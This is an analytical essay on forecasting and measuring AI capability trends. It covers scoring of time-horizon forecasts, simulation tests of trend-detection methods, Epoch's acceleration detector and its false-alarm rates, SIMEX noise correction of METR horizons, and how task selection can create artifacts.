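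By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could be measured.

The November result suggests the January forecast wasn't so bad. A work week is about 40 hours, which is Cotra's 80th percentile, and a calibrated forecaster should see results that high about one time in five. Reaching 100 hours would take 1.3 more doublings, or nearly five months at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports. However, the year isn't over, and newer models may already be ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

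The 12-hour estimate may also have been too high. Starting from 12 hours in February, even METR's old long-run doubling time of 196 days would give 38 hours by the end of December. That is close to the reported work week, although growth since 2024 had been much faster than the old rate. A lucky score for Opus 4.6 or the new tasks could explain the apparent slowdown. Cotra anticipated in January that METR would need new tasks, but didn't account for their effect on the result in the forecast.

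Forecasts without numbers can be even harder to score. In *Hurtling through 2026*, written mid-year, Cotra revisits a prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The outcome was more ambiguous on a closer look, although the prediction had seemed clearly wrong after AI proved dozens of theorems.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test keeps its tasks fixed and includes some that are much harder than the forecast requires. A suite that becomes unreliable above 16 hours can't be used to check a forecast of 24 hours. If testers have to change suites, they should run the same models on both, chosen from across the range of scores. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch between METR's suites would take about 31 shared models, but only seven are available.

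The testers should also hold the agent software and the computing budget constant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with simple software, and 62.2% with the best public software. That difference is larger than any of the forecast errors on that benchmark.

The rule for including models could be "every model that these five developers release by 1 December, tested within 60 days". Several closing dates would be better than one, given what happened with Minerva. Forecasters should name the rival curves in advance, including "no change" and a precisely defined recent rate. Testers should publish every outcome, including tests they abandoned, just as preregistered scaling studies report undetermined results.

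The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The logarithmic score, −ln p, is one such rule, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and reports 70%, expects a score of 0.61. Reporting 90% instead would raise the expected score to 0.76, because the penalty is so large if the event doesn't happen.

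Cotra's percentiles divide the possible horizons into four ranges, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The rival forecasts in this example start from Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon and use growth rates METR measured on the original suite. Each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on its prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.85 doublings, about the same spread as Cotra's.

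| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | Chance of 24–40 hours | Chance of over 40 hours | Score if 24–40 | Score if over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 24 hours | 30% | 20% | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| No change | 5 hours | 0.3% | 0.02% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 20 hours | 26% | 12% | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Doubling every 109 days (since 2024) | 62 hours | 17% | 77% | 1.74 | 0.26 |

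"No change" scores terribly either way. Which of the other forecasts scores best depends on whether the result is above or below 40 hours. At 39 hours Cotra's forecast does, and at 41 the recent rate does by a wide margin, although METR can't measure horizons anywhere near that precisely. Scoring each forecast by the height of its bell curve at the result, instead of by its ranges, removes the jump. At exactly 40 hours, the recent rate would then beat Cotra's forecast by only about 0.1.

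Separating forecasts this close would take many reasonably independent results. In Costa's collection of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from METR's revised suite. If that suite's long tasks happen to suit AI, all 52 could mislead a forecaster in the same direction.

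## Testing trend methods on simulated data

A straight line can fit a strongly curved path very well. Suppose capability grows as y = t² between t = 0 and t = 1. Three-quarters of the gain comes in the second half, yet a straight line fitted to the path has an R-squared of 0.94. If capability grows as y = √t instead, 71% of the gain comes in the first half, and R-squared is 0.96. An analyst who looked only at R-squared would call both paths nearly linear, even though the first speeds up and the second slows down.

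Having only a few data points makes this worse. Five yearly records of 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10 have an R-squared of 0.96, although the gain in some years is four times the gain in others. Measurement error also hides much of the curvature. With six evenly spaced points and typical errors of a tenth of the total rise, a standard test would usually fail to distinguish t² or √t from a straight line.

In a simulation test, the analyst makes up a true course of capability, applies the usual method for producing trends to it, and checks whether the resulting trend matches. Checking a forecast against later results can also show that a curve is wrong, but only after new models come out, and the true course of capability remains unknown.

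### How to run a simulation test

1. Invent a true path for capability. It could rise steadily, slow down, or rise steadily with one sudden step.
2. Generate benchmarks and models by written rules. A designer's rule might be "release a test on which the best model scores 20%, and replace it when the best model passes 90%". A release rule might be "ten companies each release a model every six months, and hold back any that scores below their last one".
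3. Put the invented scores through the real pipeline. Delete the results that developers wouldn't publish, keep only the record-setters, put the scores on one scale and fit the curve, with the same program that handles the real data.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times for each path, with new random errors each time.
5. Compare the slopes and bends that the method reports with the true ones.

The number of simulation runs matters because the results are noisy. If a method gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a thousand runs will measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, while a hundred runs will measure it only to within about four.

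A method can't detect a slowdown if it reports one about as often for steady histories as for slowing ones. In a simple case, one can calculate these rates directly instead of simulating thousands of histories. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, and the true index rises by 14 points a year in the first half of the record and 7 points a year in the second. The analyst fits a quadratic curve and reports a slowdown if the curve bends down more than it would in 95% of steady histories.

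| Models in the record | Typical error in each score | Slowdowns found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, over 21 months | 2.5 points | 29% | 5% |
| 8, over 21 months | 1 point | 85% | 5% |
| 16, over 45 months | 2.5 points | 93% | 5% |

An error of 2.5 points is realistic for the early models on Epoch AI's index. In the first row, the method misses seven out of ten slowdowns in which the pace halves, so a report of "no slowdown" would be very weak evidence that there wasn't one. A straight line fitted to that history would have an R-squared of 0.97 even if the scores contained no errors.

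Some trend methods can't show a slowdown, whatever the data. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves and restricted five of them to growth that is steady or speeding up. Fitted to gently slowing data, those five would become nearly straight lines. The sixth was a single straight line, so only the other two, which allow separate slopes for different periods or kinds of model, could show slower growth. This design is reasonable for testing whether progress had accelerated, but it could have missed a mild, gradual slowdown on WeirdML, where the single straight line predicted best.

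Epoch also prepared the real data in four ways. One followed the record day by day and filled in the gaps between releases, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions. That is reassuring about the choice of models, but all four versions used the same scores, so any artifact in the scores would affect all of them.

Resampling has the same limitation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* randomly drops 20% of the points on METR's chart, several thousand times, and compares the fit of one straight line with that of two joined lines. The two lines usually fit better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters, so the bend doesn't depend on one or two models with lucky results. But a bend caused by a change in the tasks would also appear in most of the resampled charts, and the author acknowledges that METR's method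 could be responsible.

### An acceleration planted in invented data

The most relevant published test is in the paper behind the Epoch index. Ho and colleagues examined how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration, such as one caused by AI automating AI research. In a typical set-up, they simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Model capability rose in a straight line until 2027 and then faster, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded any score below 5% or above 95%.

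They then estimated capability from the remaining scores, as they would with real scores, and fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models. The program had to find the date of the bend by itself. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from 0.5 to 4 times its baseline level. It was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

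The program also found accelerations in histories that had none. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled its pace, and the program always catches a real doubling. After an alarm, the observer should raise that estimate to only 40% at the average false alarm rate. The estimate would be 64% at the lowest rate and 32% at the highest.

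Ho and colleagues say in the paper that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations but shouldn't be treated as definitive. They are less careful in their web summary for Epoch, where they say they can "reliably" detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months and leave out the false alarms.

Oddly, the size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the program found it. The program found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. Some of the quick detections may have been false alarms that would have occurred without any acceleration. Another possible reason is that models improving eight times as fast would soon become too capable for benchmarks that were still getting harder at the old pace, and the researchers discarded scores above 95%. The formula printed in the paper adds noise to the models' capability only before the acceleration.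 If the program did the same, the later slope would have been unrealistically easy to measure.

The same method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in real data from April 2024. If steady histories often give a ratio above 2, they must give one above 1.95 at least as often, so the ratio by itself is weak evidence of a real change. The comparison is loose, because the real record after the break was longer than the two or three months in which the method raised its alarms on simulated data. The false alarm rates may also have changed, because the published ones describe an older method. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026.

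Ho and colleagues planted only sudden accelerations, so their test can't show whether the index would reveal a slowdown or a gradual acceleration. *Jolting Technologies (2025)* used a wider range of paths, including exponential growth, growth that levels off, and "jolting" growth, in which the acceleration itself increases. But it generated the agents' performance directly, so it tested the detection program without testing the effect of choosing benchmarks.

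The Epoch simulation also set the difficulty of benchmarks without regard to what models could do at the time. Real designers take this into account, so it would be more realistic to set each new benchmark's difficulty slightly above the ability of the best current model. The simulated benchmarks may also have been too independent of one another. Lizka suggests that 20 real benchmarks showing the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. If so, the uncertainty in their average is about 2.6 times as large as it would be for 20 independent benchmarks.

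### Adding noise to estimate its effect

An analyst can also start from real data and add errors. Barry did this in the March 2026 note for METR to find out how much time horizons change when there are errors in the human completion times.

Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, just as record-setting scores tend to be lucky ones. An agent that solves these tasks gets credit for more hours than it should.

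Nobody can remove these errors directly, so Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds more random error to the task lengths, recalculates the horizons, and repeats this 200 times for each level of added error. Barry then fitted the formula

(horizon with added noise) / (original horizon) = e^(βλ),

where λ is the amount of added noise, measured as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and β is the number to estimate. The original data have λ = 0, and data without any noise would have λ = −1. The corrected horizon is therefore the original one times e^(−β).

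The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means that doubling the noise typically raised the horizon by 56%, since 1/1.56 is 0.64, but 95% of the results were between no change and a rise of 150%. For frontier models in general, Barry roughly estimates that removing the noise would lower 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

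The correction also brings estimates from different fitting methods closer together. Four of the curves Barry tried gave Opus 4.6 time horizons ranging from about 8 to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. The lowest of the four original estimates came from giving all the models the same slope, and the correction lowered it by only 6%. As a simpler check, Barry capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

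The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. A 36% cut in the horizon is about 0.64 doublings, or two and a half months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the error is that large for the newest model and negligible for older ones, it makes the trend steeper at the end but can't explain the many earlier doublings.

SIMEX also depends on the kind of error the analyst assumes. Barry assumed that each task's time estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and that errors on different tasks are independent. If METR had underestimated the times for all its long tasks, for instance by giving those tasks to stronger professionals, this simulation wouldn't reveal it.

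### What a chosen set of tasks can create

*How to game the METR plot* claims that METR's exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve, because each extra task that a model solves continues the trend. An analyst could test this claim on simulated data too. The line would bend if the number of extra tasks solved each year shrank, so fitting a logistic curve doesn't always produce an exponential trend.

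The essay's other two points, that METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier and that developers train on similar tasks, are harder to dismiss. If developers delayed each release until the model could solve about 14 more tasks, enough for one doubling on an evenly spaced suite, and released one every six months, the chart would show a perfect exponential. An analyst could simulate that rule and vary it. A realistic suite would also reproduce Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

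The clearest demonstration of an artifact in time-horizon data comes from a separate question, whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, generated data in which the risk of failure per minute was constant within every task but differed between tasks, then fitted the usual Weibull curve. Its shape parameter should be 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls, but the fit gave 0.532. Differences between tasks can therefore make success rates fall more slowly at longer task lengths, which several analyses had taken as evidence that agents become less likely to fail later in a task.

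An agent can seem to become more reliable as tasks get longer when the tasks are a mixture of two kinds. Suppose that on half of the tasks, each extra hour of length halves the agent's chance of success, and that on the other half it takes four extra hours to halve it. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 67% of the rate on nearly instant tasks, while the rate on eight-hour tasks is 83% of the rate on seven-hour tasks. The proportional drop shrinks only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

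Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a comparable two-hour task, so the success curves for single runs and for pairs of runs are exactly one doubling of task length apart. But the choice of tasks can distort this distance too. Zhao calculated that if an analysis included each task with a probability equal to the agent's chance of failing it, the estimated distance would be 1.14 doublings. If the probability equalled the chance of success, the estimate would be 1.73 doublings, and a constant risk would again look like a falling one.

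### From a possible artifact to an actual one

These calculations show what a selection rule would do if people followed it. A researcher who makes steady progress look like it is accelerating in simulated data has shown that the artifact is possible under those assumptions, but still needs evidence that real testers, developers or analysts followed the rule.

That evidence is hard to find because designers seldom record their rules. METR (2026) says that the distribution its tasks come from is not well defined, and that reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. An outsider can therefore simulate several plausible rules for METR's suite, but not the actual one.

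*Living Synthetic Benchmarks (2025)* warns that researchers who introduce a statistical method can design, run and report their simulations in ways that favour it. It proposes keeping the development of new methods separate from the creation of test data, and running every method on the same growing collection of data. For capability trends, critics of an index could contribute simulated histories for which they think it would give wrong results, and the index's makers could run their published program on all of them.

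Real benchmark data can also rule out some of the simulation's assumptions. A rule that reproduces the real trend should also reproduce details such as how often models set new records, how long benchmarks last, and how well models score on new benchmarks. Real benchmarks have started at very different scores, so starting every simulated benchmark at 20% is unrealistic. It would be better to draw the starting scores from real benchmarks. If the artifact disappeared after that change, it probably came from the simplified rule.
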